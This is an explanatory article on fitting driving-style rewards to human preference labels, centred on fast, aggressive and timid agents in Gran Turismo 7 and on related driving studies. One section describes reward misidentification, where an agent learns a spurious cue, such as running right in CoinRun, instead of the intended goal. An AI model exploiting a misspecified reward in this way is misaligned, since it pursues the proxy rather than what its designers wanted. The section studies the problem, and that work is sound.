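These judges are an extreme case. A team can avoid such conflicts by relying on one judge, but the reward then reflects that person's idea of the style. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, for example, one author gave all the human feedback that guided the searches. With several judges, the simplest remedy is to record who gave each label and fit a separate reward for each judge. Muslimani and colleagues did this for Reacher and Hopper, but left reconciling several experts to future work. If the rewards differ widely, the designers can ask the judges what they meant before combining their judgments. Some models can also handle several judges at once.

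### Close racing and clumsy contact

Aggression is only one cause of collisions. An aggressive but skilled driver who leaves half a metre on every pass may finish a race without touching anyone, while a nervous driver who misjudges three braking points may hit three cars. A reward function that measures aggression by contact will rank the nervous driver as more aggressive.

Contact can even interfere with the driving style. Muslimani and colleagues note that heavy contact can make a car spin and that running off the track slows it down, so a driver who hits a rival may lose the place they were fighting for.

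*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) defines aggressiveness by distance instead. The designer sets two margins in metres, one along the track and one across it. Smaller margins encourage more assertive passing, and larger ones produce cautious driving. The agent learned this at Sarthe, in more than 500 cars. A margin describes how close the driver is willing to get, whether or not the cars touch. It could also help tell the two drivers above apart, since the skilled one is close on every pass, while the nervous one is usually far away and occasionally much too close.

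Muslimani and colleagues cite this work for the style-conditioned policy that drove their recorded races, but they don't say which style settings they used. If they used these margins, the races the experts ranked differed mainly in how close the agent would get, and the program had to fit the rankings using features for contact and ground gained.

### Features that merely accompany the style

A fitted reward can also depend on features unrelated to the style. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found that rewards learned from preferences go wrong more often when the data include irrelevant features, when the labels are noisy and when the reward model's inputs omit something that matters. A policy trained on such a reward tends to move into situations outside the training data,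 where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low.

To see how this happens, suppose that the drivers in a set of recorded road drives flash their headlights exactly twice whenever they force a pass. With weights $w_p$ for forced passes and $w_f$ for flashes, the return of every recorded drive is

$$w_p \times \text{passes} + w_f \times \text{flashes} = (w_p + 2w_f) \times \text{passes}.$$

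Every recorded drive has two flashes per forced pass, so a reward of 1 per forced pass and a reward of 0.5 per flash give each drive the same return and have the same TAC. But the two rewards train very different drivers, because an agent with the second can earn reward by staying behind another car and flashing its lights for the whole drive. Testing on held-back labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because those drives also have two flashes per pass.

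*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar failure in CoinRun, a game where the agent must collect a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and agents learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin.

The Gran Turismo reward has some protection from this, since the program could adjust only a few weights on features people had chosen as relevant. A neural network that receives all of the car's sensor data has much less. The remedy is to include drives in which the two behaviors occur separately, where the driver flashes without passing or passes without flashing. Someone has to suspect the link first, which is a good reason to watch the trained agent drive and then collect labels on its new drives.

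Tien and colleagues describe the problem of missing information, which is common in racing. If an expert excuses a tap because the car ahead braked early, but the data doesn't record the braking, the label looks inconsistent with the labels for similar taps.

### Summed reward or regret

The Bradley–Terry model, as researchers usually apply it, assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how well the driver chose. They measure this by regret, the gap between the best return that was available and what the driver's choices left possible. When each action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is

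$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return that any driver could still collect from situation $s$. Regret is zero if every choice was the best one available. The probability that a judge prefers clip A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}.$$

Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips, one of a car that escapes a brick wall with a scrape and one that ends when a car is about to crash into a brick wall. The second clip has the higher total reward because the scrape has a penalty and the crash would come after the clip ends. Most people would presumably still prefer the first.

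A racing example with invented numbers illustrates the arithmetic. In one three-second clip, the driver starts out sliding sideways after a knock and catches the slide perfectly. In another, the driver starts on a clear straight but misses the braking point, so the clip ends with the car heading for the gravel. The reward is metres of progress, and $V^*$ covers the time up to 15 seconds after the clip starts.

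| | Catches the slide | Misses the braking point |
|---|---|---|
| Best total available at the start (m) | 400 | 600 |
| Reward in the clip (m) | 60 | 150 |
| Best total still available at the end (m) | 340 | 250 |
| Regret (m) | 0 | 200 |

The driver who missed the braking point has 90 metres more summed reward, but the driver who caught the slide has 200 metres less regret. If a judge prefers the second driver and the program models preferences using summed reward, it will count the label as evidence that progress is bad.

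Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 labels from 50 people recruited online. They first taught these people a simple game about steering a delivery van across a grid, with a payment for reaching the destination and a large fine for hitting a sheep. The cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. In other words, the models typically gave the answers people chose a probability of 54% and 57%. Regret describes people better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. (Ties account for some of this, since no model can have a loss below 0.69 on a tie.)

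With about 180 labels or more, the regret and summed-reward models both always led to near-optimal routes, but the regret model did so more often when there were fewer labels. However, the team had collected some of the labels specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those labels it did worse than moving at random.

Regret is harder to fit because $V^*$ changes whenever the weights do. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ using policies prepared in advance for other reward functions, which is easy on a ten-by-ten grid but takes a lot of computation in Gran Turismo.

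The choice between the two models probably matters little for the expert labels in Gran Turismo. Knox and colleagues show that the models are equivalent when both trajectories begin in the same situation and run to the end of the task, and actions have deterministic outcomes. The experts compared whole races in the same car, all starting from last place, so these conditions roughly hold, although the opponents add some randomness. The models can differ most on clips of one or two seconds, like those that Christiano and colleagues used.

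Regret also depends on how many opportunities a driver had. Suppose a driver in one clip has two chances to shove someone and takes both, while a driver in another has ten chances and takes four. If the reward is one point per shove, the second driver has the higher total but also a regret of six for the missed chances, while the first has a regret of zero. Either could reasonably be called more aggressive. An expert who counts incidents will choose the second driver, and one who judges character will probably choose the first.

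*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. The program then fits the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best available choice and negative for any other, so catching a slide perfectly and leading on an empty track both score zero at every step. An agent that maximised the exact advantage would still learn to make the best choices. But the advantage depends on what lies ahead and who is nearby, so a reward with a few fixed features can't reproduce it, and the fitted weights will distort it.

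Designers can also influence how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery game and changed only the question, with nine people for each wording. Compared with asking which path people preferred, asking which had "better immediate outcomes" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved answers slightly towards regret, but the shift was not statistically significant. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had a clearer effect. However, when people trained in regret on one game and then labelled another, the training no longer changed their answers measurably, perhaps because it had tired them out.

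An expert may label the same videos differently when asked "Which race had more contact?" than when asked "Which driver took more liberties?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from those answers. An expert who knows the labels will train a game opponent might rank races by how much fun the driver would be to race against.

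### Whose preference the labels measure

An aggressive opponent in a game mostly affects the player racing against it, and that player had no say in the Gran Turismo labels. On the road, the obvious person to ask is the one in the car, though they may want it to drive differently from how they drive themselves.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. They also preferred the style they *thought* was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively than that. Their preferences varied with the traffic situation.

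This is a problem for methods that learn from demonstrations. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) adjusted reward weights until the drives their planning software favoured had the same average feature totals as a human driver's. The learned weights brought the planner closer to human driving than an expert's hand-tuned weights did. But if passengers want something calmer than their own driving, imitating that driving more closely doesn't give them the style they want. Comparisons avoid this mistake because a passenger can prefer a drive they would never have driven.

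Other findings are less clear on whether people want a car that drives like them. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports a survey of 352 people, most of whom wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. Those who trusted or somewhat trusted the technology expected a car to behave much as they did. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which Basu and colleagues' results suggest are too flattering. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) cite two studies on each side and consider the question open. Some of the conflict could disappear if studies distinguished how people drive from how they think they drive.

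Schwager and colleagues learn from the corrections drivers make while the car is driving. Their system controls only speed, using a map to plan it for each point on the route. The driver can override the system with the pedals or change the set speed. A pedal correction shows where the driver was dissatisfied and roughly how much faster or slower they wanted to go, neither of which a preference label records.

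People react late and overcorrect, so the program adjusts their pedal inputs instead of copying them directly. It moves the start of each correction back by half the correction's length, up to three seconds, then averages the driver's speed with the planned speed and smooths the result. If the driver accelerates between 100 and 140 metres, the change starts at 80 metres. If the plan was 60 km/h and the driver did 70, the next plan is about 65. If the driver does 70 again, the plan after that is 67.5. Changes to the set speed carry over in full.

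The team tested this in a moving simulator, on 4.5 km of winding country road, with 43 people who regularly used driver assistance. Each person started with the ordinary system, making corrections on two drives and then riding along once without correcting it. They then did the same with the adaptive system, which had already learned from their last corrections.

| | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
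|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any correction | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal correction | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All five differences were statistically significant, and 40 of the 43 people rated the adaptive system's speeds higher. The satisfaction ratings are the more valuable result because, according to Schwager and colleagues, earlier work on personalised driving usually measured only how well a model copied someone's manual driving.

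All the drivers tried the adaptive system second, when they knew the road and the simulator better, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Set-speed corrections also fell partly because of how the team counted them. Drivers using the ordinary system had to enter the same change on every drive, and each entry counted as a correction, whereas the adaptive system remembered the change and the team didn't count remembered changes.

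The study also can't show whether people want a car that drives as they do, because it didn't include anyone's manual driving in the comparison. The ordinary system never exceeded the speed limit and braked early for lower limits. People could have wanted a livelier style than that but still a calmer one than their own.

Corrections have limits too. The program also learned from accidental ones, which drivers found irritating to undo. Several people preferred the adaptive system's speeds but rated it lower overall, mainly because it didn't explain why it was driving above or below the speed on the display. Drivers couldn't have expressed that complaint through corrections, because the pedals only change the speed.

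## Fast, aggressive and timid rewards in Gran Turismo 7

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from labels would produce fast, aggressive and timid drivers. For each style, they fitted a reward six times with Soft-TAC and six times with cross-entropy, and trained a new agent on each result. They also trained agents on the default reward for comparison, which brings the total to at least 48 training runs. (At one point the appendix lists nine runs for the aggressive agents, but the published weights and test statistics fit six.)

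The agents trained at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the track in the labelled recordings. They had to drive all 552 of the game's cars, but the labels covered only 19, so about 97% of the cars in the final tests were not used to fit the rewards.

### How the agents trained

The agents learned with QR-SAC (quantile-regression soft actor-critic), the algorithm that Wurman and colleagues developed for GT Sophy. It trains the policy together with other neural networks, called critics, which predict the return that will follow an action. Training repeats four steps:

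1. Fifteen PlayStations run the game with the latest policy and send each step of driving to a store that holds up to 10 million steps.
2. The training program draws 512 steps from the store.
3. It adjusts the policy to favour actions for which the critics predict a higher return.
4. It adjusts the critics to bring their predictions closer to the rewards that followed.

An ordinary critic predicts only the average return. In QR-SAC, each critic predicts 32 values, spread from the worst outcomes to the best. This suits racing, where the same late dive can end in a pass or a spin. The target for the $i$-th value is

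$$y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^N \Big[ Z_i(s_{t+N}, a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s_{t+N}) \Big].$$

The sum contains the rewards that the agent collected over the next $N$ steps. $Z_i$ is the critic's prediction of the rewards after those steps, if the policy $\pi$ takes action $a'$ in situation $s_{t+N}$. The last term is the small bonus for varied actions, with $\alpha = 0.01$. The final version of GT Sophy used $N = 7$, so each target contained 0.7 seconds of actual rewards. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average of the 32 values.

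The learned weights affect this process only through the rewards $r$. Within a style, Muslimani and colleagues used the same algorithm, cars and track for every agent. Each run had about 2,200 epochs of 6,000 updates, or about 13 million updates.

The fast agents practised alone, while the others practised in traffic, in scenarios like those Wurman and colleagues designed for GT Sophy. In the basic scenarios, the agent started at a random point and speed with up to seven opponents nearby and drove for 150 seconds. Short exercises also covered the crowded start, the final chicane (a tight series of bends) and passing in the slipstream, the region of low air resistance behind a fast car. Wurman and colleagues added these exercises because a whole race may offer few or no chances for a slipstream pass.

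### The learned weights

The table gives typical weights, with the range over the six runs in brackets.

| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: progress | about 7 (3.9–8.2) | 0.5 (0.47–0.51) | 1.0 |
| Aggressive: overtaking | 2.7–2.8 | 1.4 (1.2–1.7) | 0.5 |
| Aggressive: collision penalty | 0.06 (0–0.10) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Timid: overtaking | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Timid: collision penalty | 2.4 (2.2–4.9) | 0.8 (0.8–1.7) | 0.5 |

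For aggressive and timid driving, the progress weight stayed at 1.0, so the other weights can be read in metres of progress. Suppose that the agent goes from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres ahead, and hits it on the way with a speed difference of 10 metres per second. It gains 60 metres on the opponent, and the squared speed difference is 100. Leaving out its own progress, the manoeuvre is worth:

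| Reward | For the pass | For the contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | −50 | −20 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 167 | −6 | 161 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | −80 | −80 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | −240 | −240 |

The pass isn't worth a hit of this size under the default reward, but it clearly is under both aggressive rewards. The timid rewards set the overtaking weight to zero, which removes both the reward for passing and the penalty for being passed, so the agent gains nothing by defending its place either.

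The runs for each style and loss mostly ended with similar reward weights, so differences between their agents come mainly from the agents' driving practice. The six aggressive Soft-TAC rewards have overtaking weights within about 3% of each other, but their agents' collision counts typically differed from the average by 7 or 8, judging by the standard error of 3.11.

### Choosing one policy from each run

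A policy's driving keeps changing even after its overall performance stops improving. Wurman and colleagues found that a later policy could be slightly better at the slipstream pass but slightly worse at the chicane. Someone therefore has to choose which saved policy to represent a training run.

Muslimani and colleagues saved the policy every five epochs, which gives around 440 per run, and tested each one on a small set of cars. They then applied a different filter for each style:

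- For fast driving, they kept policies with lap times below 0.979 of the built-in driver's in the same car.
- For aggressive driving, they dropped the slowest quarter by finishing place and by best lap, along with any policy that made fewer than seven overtaking attempts.
- For timid driving, they kept the 15% of policies with the fewest overtaking attempts.

The researchers tested the remaining policies in all 552 cars and reported the best from each run. For fast driving, that was the policy with the fastest laps. For the other styles, it was the one that drove most aggressively or most timidly, but the paper has no formula for measuring either trait. The main text gives maximising collisions as an example criterion for aggressive agents, although the filter does not use collisions.

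The team applied the same rules to the agents trained on the default reward, so comparisons within a style are reasonably fair. However, the reported policies are extreme cases, chosen partly using measurements that appear in the results. Each policy raced once in every car, so its average is unlikely to be due to chance, but that average doesn't represent how a typical policy from the same run would drive.

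### Fast driving

Each fast agent drove three laps alone in each car, and the team kept its fastest lap time. The first row of the table is that time averaged over the cars. The second row is that time divided by the built-in driver's time in the same car, so a value below 1 means the agent was faster. A lap counts as incomplete if it took 1,800 seconds or longer. The ± values are standard errors over the six runs.

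| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time (s) | 270.72 ± 0.73 | 277.71 ± 0.31 | 276.03 ± 0.21 |
| Ratio to the built-in driver | 0.971 ± 0.003 | 0.996 ± 0.001 | 0.991 ± 0.001 |
| Incomplete laps | 1.17 ± 0.40 | 11.00 ± 1.95 | 5.00 ± 1.44 |

The Soft-TAC agents lapped 5.3 seconds faster than the default agents and 7.0 seconds faster than the cross-entropy agents. The slowest of the six Soft-TAC agents was faster than every agent in the other two groups. All the differences in the table between Soft-TAC and the other rewards are statistically significant.

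A larger progress weight makes an agent faster because the other weights stay fixed. GT Sophy's reward, on which the fixed part is based, also had penalties for leaving the course, hitting walls and sliding the tyres. Multiplying a whole reward by a constant doesn't change which driving is best, so raising the progress weight to 7 has nearly the same effect as leaving it at 1.0 and cutting every penalty to a seventh. Cross-entropy's weight of 0.5 has nearly the same effect as doubling the penalties. The learned weight therefore sets how much risk the agent should take for speed.

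Smaller penalties don't always produce faster laps. When Wurman and colleagues removed the off-course penalty from GT Sophy's reward at Lago Maggiore, another track in the game, the agent became slower and left the course more often. A weight of 7 at Sarthe apparently weakened the penalties without making them useless. The agent even had fewer incomplete laps at this weight, perhaps because it misses out on more reward when it is stuck or crawling.

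The three rewards differ in one weight, and the agents get faster as it rises from 0.5 to 1.0 to 7. The labels don't establish that 7 is the right value, because they record only which lap was quicker, and under Soft-TAC a weight can keep growing until the fitting stops. A designer might have done as well or better by trying 3, 7 and 15 by hand. The experiment shows that Soft-TAC found a much better weight than the default without anyone tuning it, but not that it beats a short manual search.

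### The race from last place

The team tested the aggressive and timid agents in three-lap races, starting each one last behind 19 built-in drivers. They counted collisions in which the agent's car was moving towards the other car, times that any tyre left the track, and overtaking attempts, defined as changes from behind a nearby opponent to ahead of it. They also recorded final place, from 0 for the winner to 19 for last. The collision count mostly covers contacts that the agent drove into, because a car hit from behind is moving away from the other car.

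| Agents | Collisions | Times off track | Overtaking attempts | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 24.05 ± 3.11 | 7.90 ± 0.49 | 4.03 ± 0.55 | 16.63 ± 0.39 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 18.98 ± 4.32 | 3.94 ± 0.58 | 3.60 ± 0.77 | 16.62 ± 0.65 |
| Default, chosen by the aggressive rules | 9.28 ± 1.46 | 3.65 ± 1.03 | 4.02 ± 0.57 | 16.01 ± 0.53 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.61 ± 0.18 | 1.30 ± 0.19 | 18.19 ± 0.16 |
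| Timid, cross-entropy | 2.47 ± 0.76 | 2.75 ± 1.31 | 2.06 ± 0.46 | 17.47 ± 0.39 |
| Default, chosen by the timid rules | 4.40 ± 1.06 | 2.48 ± 0.42 | 2.72 ± 0.43 | 16.98 ± 0.31 |

Aggressive Soft-TAC agents had significantly more collisions (adjusted $p = 0.007$) and left the track significantly more often ($p = 0.02$) than agents with the default reward, but their overtaking attempts and finishing places were no better. Timid Soft-TAC agents differed significantly from the default on all four measures (adjusted $p \approx 0.02$ for each).

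The evidence that Soft-TAC beats cross-entropy is much weaker for aggressive and timid driving than for fast driving. Only one of the eight differences between the two losses is significant: aggressive Soft-TAC agents left the track twice as often as aggressive cross-entropy agents ($p = 0.002$). The difference of five collisions could easily be due to chance. For timid driving, all four differences favour Soft-TAC, but their adjusted $p$-values lie between 0.052 and 0.086. These values match one-sided tests, so two-sided tests would give about 0.10 to 0.17.

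### One reward, two collision counts

The two default rows in the table come from the same reward function, but the agents had 9.28 collisions per race in one row and 4.40 in the other. Muslimani and colleagues don't say whether the two rows come from the same training runs. If they do, the choice of saved policies explains the whole gap, but otherwise chance differences between runs may explain part of it.

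This affects the comparison between aggressive and timid Soft-TAC agents, which the paper presents as evidence that the method turns different preferences into different driving. All four differences between them are significant (adjusted $p \le 0.004$). But the team chose the aggressive agents from policies that passed often and the timid agents from policies that rarely passed, so some difference would have appeared even if both had learned from the same reward.

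The default agents give a rough estimate of that difference. The table shows the difference between the aggressive and timid Soft-TAC agents minus this estimate. The standard errors in the last column are calculated as if the four groups of agents were independent.

| | Soft-TAC: aggressive minus timid | Default: aggressive rules minus timid rules | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 23.05 | 4.88 | 18.2 ± 3.6 |
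| Times off track | 7.29 | 1.17 | 6.1 ± 1.2 |
| Overtaking attempts | 2.73 | 1.30 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Places gained | 1.56 | 0.97 | 0.6 ± 0.7 |

The two rewards clearly produce different numbers of collisions and trips off the track, since the differences are far too large for the selection rules to explain. The evidence for differences in overtaking and finishing place is weaker. The selection rules could account for nearly half of the difference in overtaking attempts and over half of the difference in finishing place, and what remains of each is less than two standard errors from zero.

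This correction is crude because selection may not shift all agents equally. An agent with almost no collision penalty could vary more from one saved policy to the next, so selection could have a larger effect on it. But the aggressive Soft-TAC agents had 24 times as many collisions as the timid ones, whereas the selection rules only about doubled the default agents' count. Selection would have had to affect the Soft-TAC agents many times more strongly to explain the 24-fold difference.

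Comparing each Soft-TAC agent with the default agents chosen by the same rules avoids most of the problem. In that comparison, the aggressive reward added about 15 collisions per race and the timid reward removed about 3. The team could also check this by choosing all the policies by one rule, such as taking the last one saved in each run, and repeating the races. This would require no new training if the team kept the saved policies.

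### Assertive racing or tolerance of contact

Muslimani and colleagues describe the aggressive Soft-TAC agents as assertive drivers whose risks didn't help them, because spinning out or driving on slow grass can cancel out what a driver gains by crowding opponents and cutting corners. The results could also mean that the agents are no more eager to pass than the default ones and just don't avoid collisions.

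An aggressive Soft-TAC agent hit other cars 24 times in three laps, or about once every 1.7 kilometres. It had six collisions per overtaking attempt, compared with about two for the default agent.

It also seems to have been worse at keeping the places it won. It started in place 19 and finished in place 16.63, a gain of 2.4 places. If each recorded attempt moved it up one place, it made 4.0 passes and lost 1.7 of those places. The default agent gained 3.0 places from the same number of passes, so it lost only about one. This supports the explanation that contact and running wide cost the aggressive agents places, but it doesn't show that they were trying harder to pass.

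Neither the cross-entropy reward nor the Soft-TAC reward has a collision penalty, but the cross-entropy reward has half the overtaking weight. The cross-entropy agents had about twice as many collisions as the default agents and left the track about as often. The Soft-TAC agents left the track twice as often as the cross-entropy agents. Removing the collision penalty may therefore account for most of the extra collisions, and the larger overtaking weight may make the agents leave the track more often. This is a guess, because nobody trained an agent with only one of the weights changed. Training one with the default overtaking weight and no collision penalty would test it.

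Earlier work on GT Sophy suggests that removing the collision penalty would be enough to cause a lot of contact. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties from its reward, without using preference labels, the agent became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged the results much too unsportsmanlike. If the labels for aggressive driving mainly taught the program to drop the collision penalty, a designer could have got the same effect by deleting that term from the reward.

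But the agents may not have been merely careless. An "attempt" counts only if the car gets ahead, so a driver who lunges down the inside ten times and fails each time has no attempts. Failed lunges that ended in contact would raise the collision count but not the number of attempts, which is the pattern in the results. The selection rules could also have hidden a difference in how often the agents passed. They excluded policies with fewer than seven attempts, whichever reward had produced them. If the default reward usually led to less passing, this filter would have removed the default policies that passed less often and left the ones that passed about as often as the Soft-TAC agents.

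The race gave the agents few chances to show some kinds of aggression, such as blocking. They started last, with no car behind them to block, and finished 17th or 18th on average, so they spent nearly the whole race chasing other cars.

These counts are better evidence that the agent tolerates contact than that it races assertively. Counting how often it pulled alongside an opponent, whether or not it got past, and measuring its distance from the car ahead before each corner would help distinguish the two. An agent could learn to race closely while still avoiding contact if its reward depended on its distance from opponents, as with the adjustable penalty zone around opponents in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*.

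### Timid driving

The timid results are easier to interpret. The timid Soft-TAC agents passed less than half as often as the default agents and finished about one place lower. They gained less than one place on average in three laps, with one collision per race. Together, these results suggest a driver who hangs back, whereas a low collision count alone could also come from a skilled driver who passes cleanly.

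They also left the track only 0.61 times per race, compared with 2.48 for the default agents. Neither of the two learned weights measures leaving the track, so this must be a side effect. A driver who isn't trying to pass can stay on the normal line through a corner, and one who leaves a gap doesn't have to swerve when the car ahead brakes. The aggressive agents left the track more often than the default agents, also without a direct incentive to do so. Both changes match the working definition of the styles, which treats trips off the track as a sign of aggression. A reward can therefore reproduce part of a style that its features don't measure, at least when the behaviours that define the style also occur together on the track.

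### Taking the fast reward to Maggiore

To test whether the fast reward was specific to Sarthe, the team trained new agents at Maggiore using the weights fitted to the Sarthe labels. Long straights dominate Sarthe. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* describes Maggiore as a mix of tight hairpins, fast and slow corners, and a straight long enough for slipstreaming.

It wasn't obvious that the reward would transfer, because Wurman and colleagues had adjusted GT Sophy's reward by hand for each track. At Sarthe, for example, they dropped the tyre-slip penalty and made the off-course penalty grow with speed instead of speed squared.

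| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time (s) | 135.85 ± 0.20 | 137.39 ± 0.31 | 136.33 ± 0.11 |
| Ratio to the built-in driver | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Incomplete laps | 0 | 15 | 1 |

At Maggiore, the Soft-TAC reward again produced the fastest agents, but its lead over the default was 0.35% of the lap time, down from 1.9% at Sarthe. Muslimani and colleagues report no significance tests for Maggiore. The lead is small, at 0.48 seconds, but probably real, since it is about twice its standard error. The 1.5-second lead over cross-entropy is more certain.

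Only a single number, the progress weight, transferred, and the agents still had to learn the new track from scratch. The smaller lead suggests that 7 is closer to a good weight for Sarthe than for Maggiore. This would make sense if the risks that a high progress weight encourages hurt an agent more on a track with more corners.

The team reports no such test for the aggressive and timid rewards, where the track may matter more. At Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues found that raising the penalty for any collision made GT Sophy very timid, so they added a more selective penalty for that track. The same collision weight might produce a different style on another track. With almost no collision penalty, an agent at Maggiore might force its way past other cars at the hairpins, or it might just hit more cars.

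## One model for several drivers or styles

Muslimani and colleagues trained a new agent for every reward they fitted. Fitting one or two weights takes little compute, but each training run took 15 PlayStations and produced an agent that drives in only one style. A game designer who wants 19 opponents with different driving styles would need 19 runs, plus another for each intermediate style, and a carmaker couldn't do a separate run for every customer.

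Sharing one model across drivers or styles can reduce the number of labels needed, the amount of training, or both. The methods differ in what they learn and in how much the user can still change afterwards.

### Sorting rankings from different judges

Sometimes a team has rankings from several people but no record of who gave which. Fitting one reward to all the rankings can produce a style that none of those people intended. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) describes how to fit several rewards at once. It assumes $M$ experts, each with their own weights $w_m$, so that expert $m$ gives drive $A$ the return $R_m(A) = w_m \cdot \Phi(A)$.

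The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. It assumes that a person picks their top drive from the whole group, then the top one from those left, and so on. The probability that expert $m$ produces the ranking $x = (A_1, \dots, A_K)$ is

$$P_m(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_m(A_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R_m(A_j)}}.$$

If expert $m$ supplied a share $\alpha_m$ of the rankings, the likelihood of all $N$ of them is

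$$L = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m P_m(x_n).$$

The program searches for the weights and shares that maximize this. It can then estimate which expert gave each ranking. The probability that expert $m$ gave ranking $x$ is $\alpha_m P_m(x)$ divided by the sum of $\alpha_k P_k(x)$ over all experts $k$.

Pairwise comparisons can make this impossible. Suppose that half the passengers like speed and the other half dislike it equally strongly, so their weights are $w$ and $-w$. If two drives differ by $d$ in return for the first group, a random passenger picks the first drive with probability

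$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{d}} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This holds for every pair and every $w$, so even a million answers would look the same as answers from people who don't care about speed.

Rankings of three drives do reveal the two groups. Take a slow, a medium and a brisk drive, with returns of 0, 1 and 2 for the passengers who like speed and 0, −1 and −2 for the others:

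| | Two opposed groups | Everyone guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two orders with the medium drive in the middle | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Each of the other four orders | 12.2% | 16.7% |

Passengers in both groups tend to rank the medium drive in the middle, so it is there in 51% of the rankings, compared with 33% if everyone ranked the drives at random. The program can detect this difference without knowing who gave which ranking.

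Counting the unknowns gives a rough idea of how long the rankings must be. For a fixed group of $K$ drives, the data give $K! - 1$ independent frequencies, because the frequencies of the $K!$ possible orders sum to one. The mixture has $M - 1$ independent shares and $K - 1$ differences in return for each of the $M$ experts, which makes $MK - 1$ unknowns. With two experts, pairs give one frequency for three unknowns, rankings of three give five frequencies for five unknowns, and rankings of four give 23 frequencies for seven unknowns. Rankings of three are a risky choice, because having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

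Bıyık used earlier theory about such mixtures to choose the length of his rankings. That theory covers a fixed list of items, whereas his rewards depend on features and apply to any drive. Using the same weights for many different groups of drives constrains the unknowns and should make the mixture easier to identify, but the example with $w$ and $-w$ shows that comparing pairs is still not always enough.

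Even long rankings can separate the experts only if they disagree about drives they ranked, and each expert must provide enough rankings to estimate their weights. Someone also has to choose how many experts to look for. The learned rewards are unlabelled, so a person must watch the drives each one favours to work out what style it represents.

Of the 21 expert rankings in the Gran Turismo data, 12 cover only three races, so a mixture fitted to all 21 would depend heavily on the other nine rankings. A mixture also doesn't remove the larger burden of a separate training run for each recovered reward.

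### A slider fitted to comparisons

To save training, several styles have to share one policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, trained a single driving model that takes a number for aggressiveness as an input. They learned the number from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, but applied it to single moments instead of whole drives. In place of a return, each action gets a score for how aggressive it is in its situation. (The action includes both the controls and the planned path.) The whole model minimises

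$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$ is the average difference between the model's action and a human driver's action in the same situation. During training, an encoder takes the situation and the human's action and compresses them into the style value and a second code, which captures whatever else varied. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}$ keeps that second code close to a standard normal distribution. A driving network then learns to reproduce the human's action from the situation, the style value and the second code.

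On the road, the user sets the style value with a slider from −1 to 1, and the program sets the second code to zero because there is no human action to encode. The model imitates recorded drivers and never learns from a reward by trial and error, so it depends on recordings that cover the whole range of the slider. Liu and colleagues therefore asked people to deliberately vary their style while driving a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

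To save on annotation, the team had a program, rather than people, compare pairs of moments using an aggressiveness formula the team wrote. The formula's score rises with speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises with closeness to that vehicle and with distance from the lane line. The team notes that users could change the formula or supply human labels instead.

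At higher settings, the car planned faster left turns and overtook traffic that it followed at lower settings. On 20 random simulated routes, it safely covered 92% of the distance on average. A version without the second code covered 62%, which is strong evidence that a style value alone leaves out too much of how people drive. A rival model with three discrete styles covered 79%, but results varied so much between routes that the 13-point gap could be due to chance.

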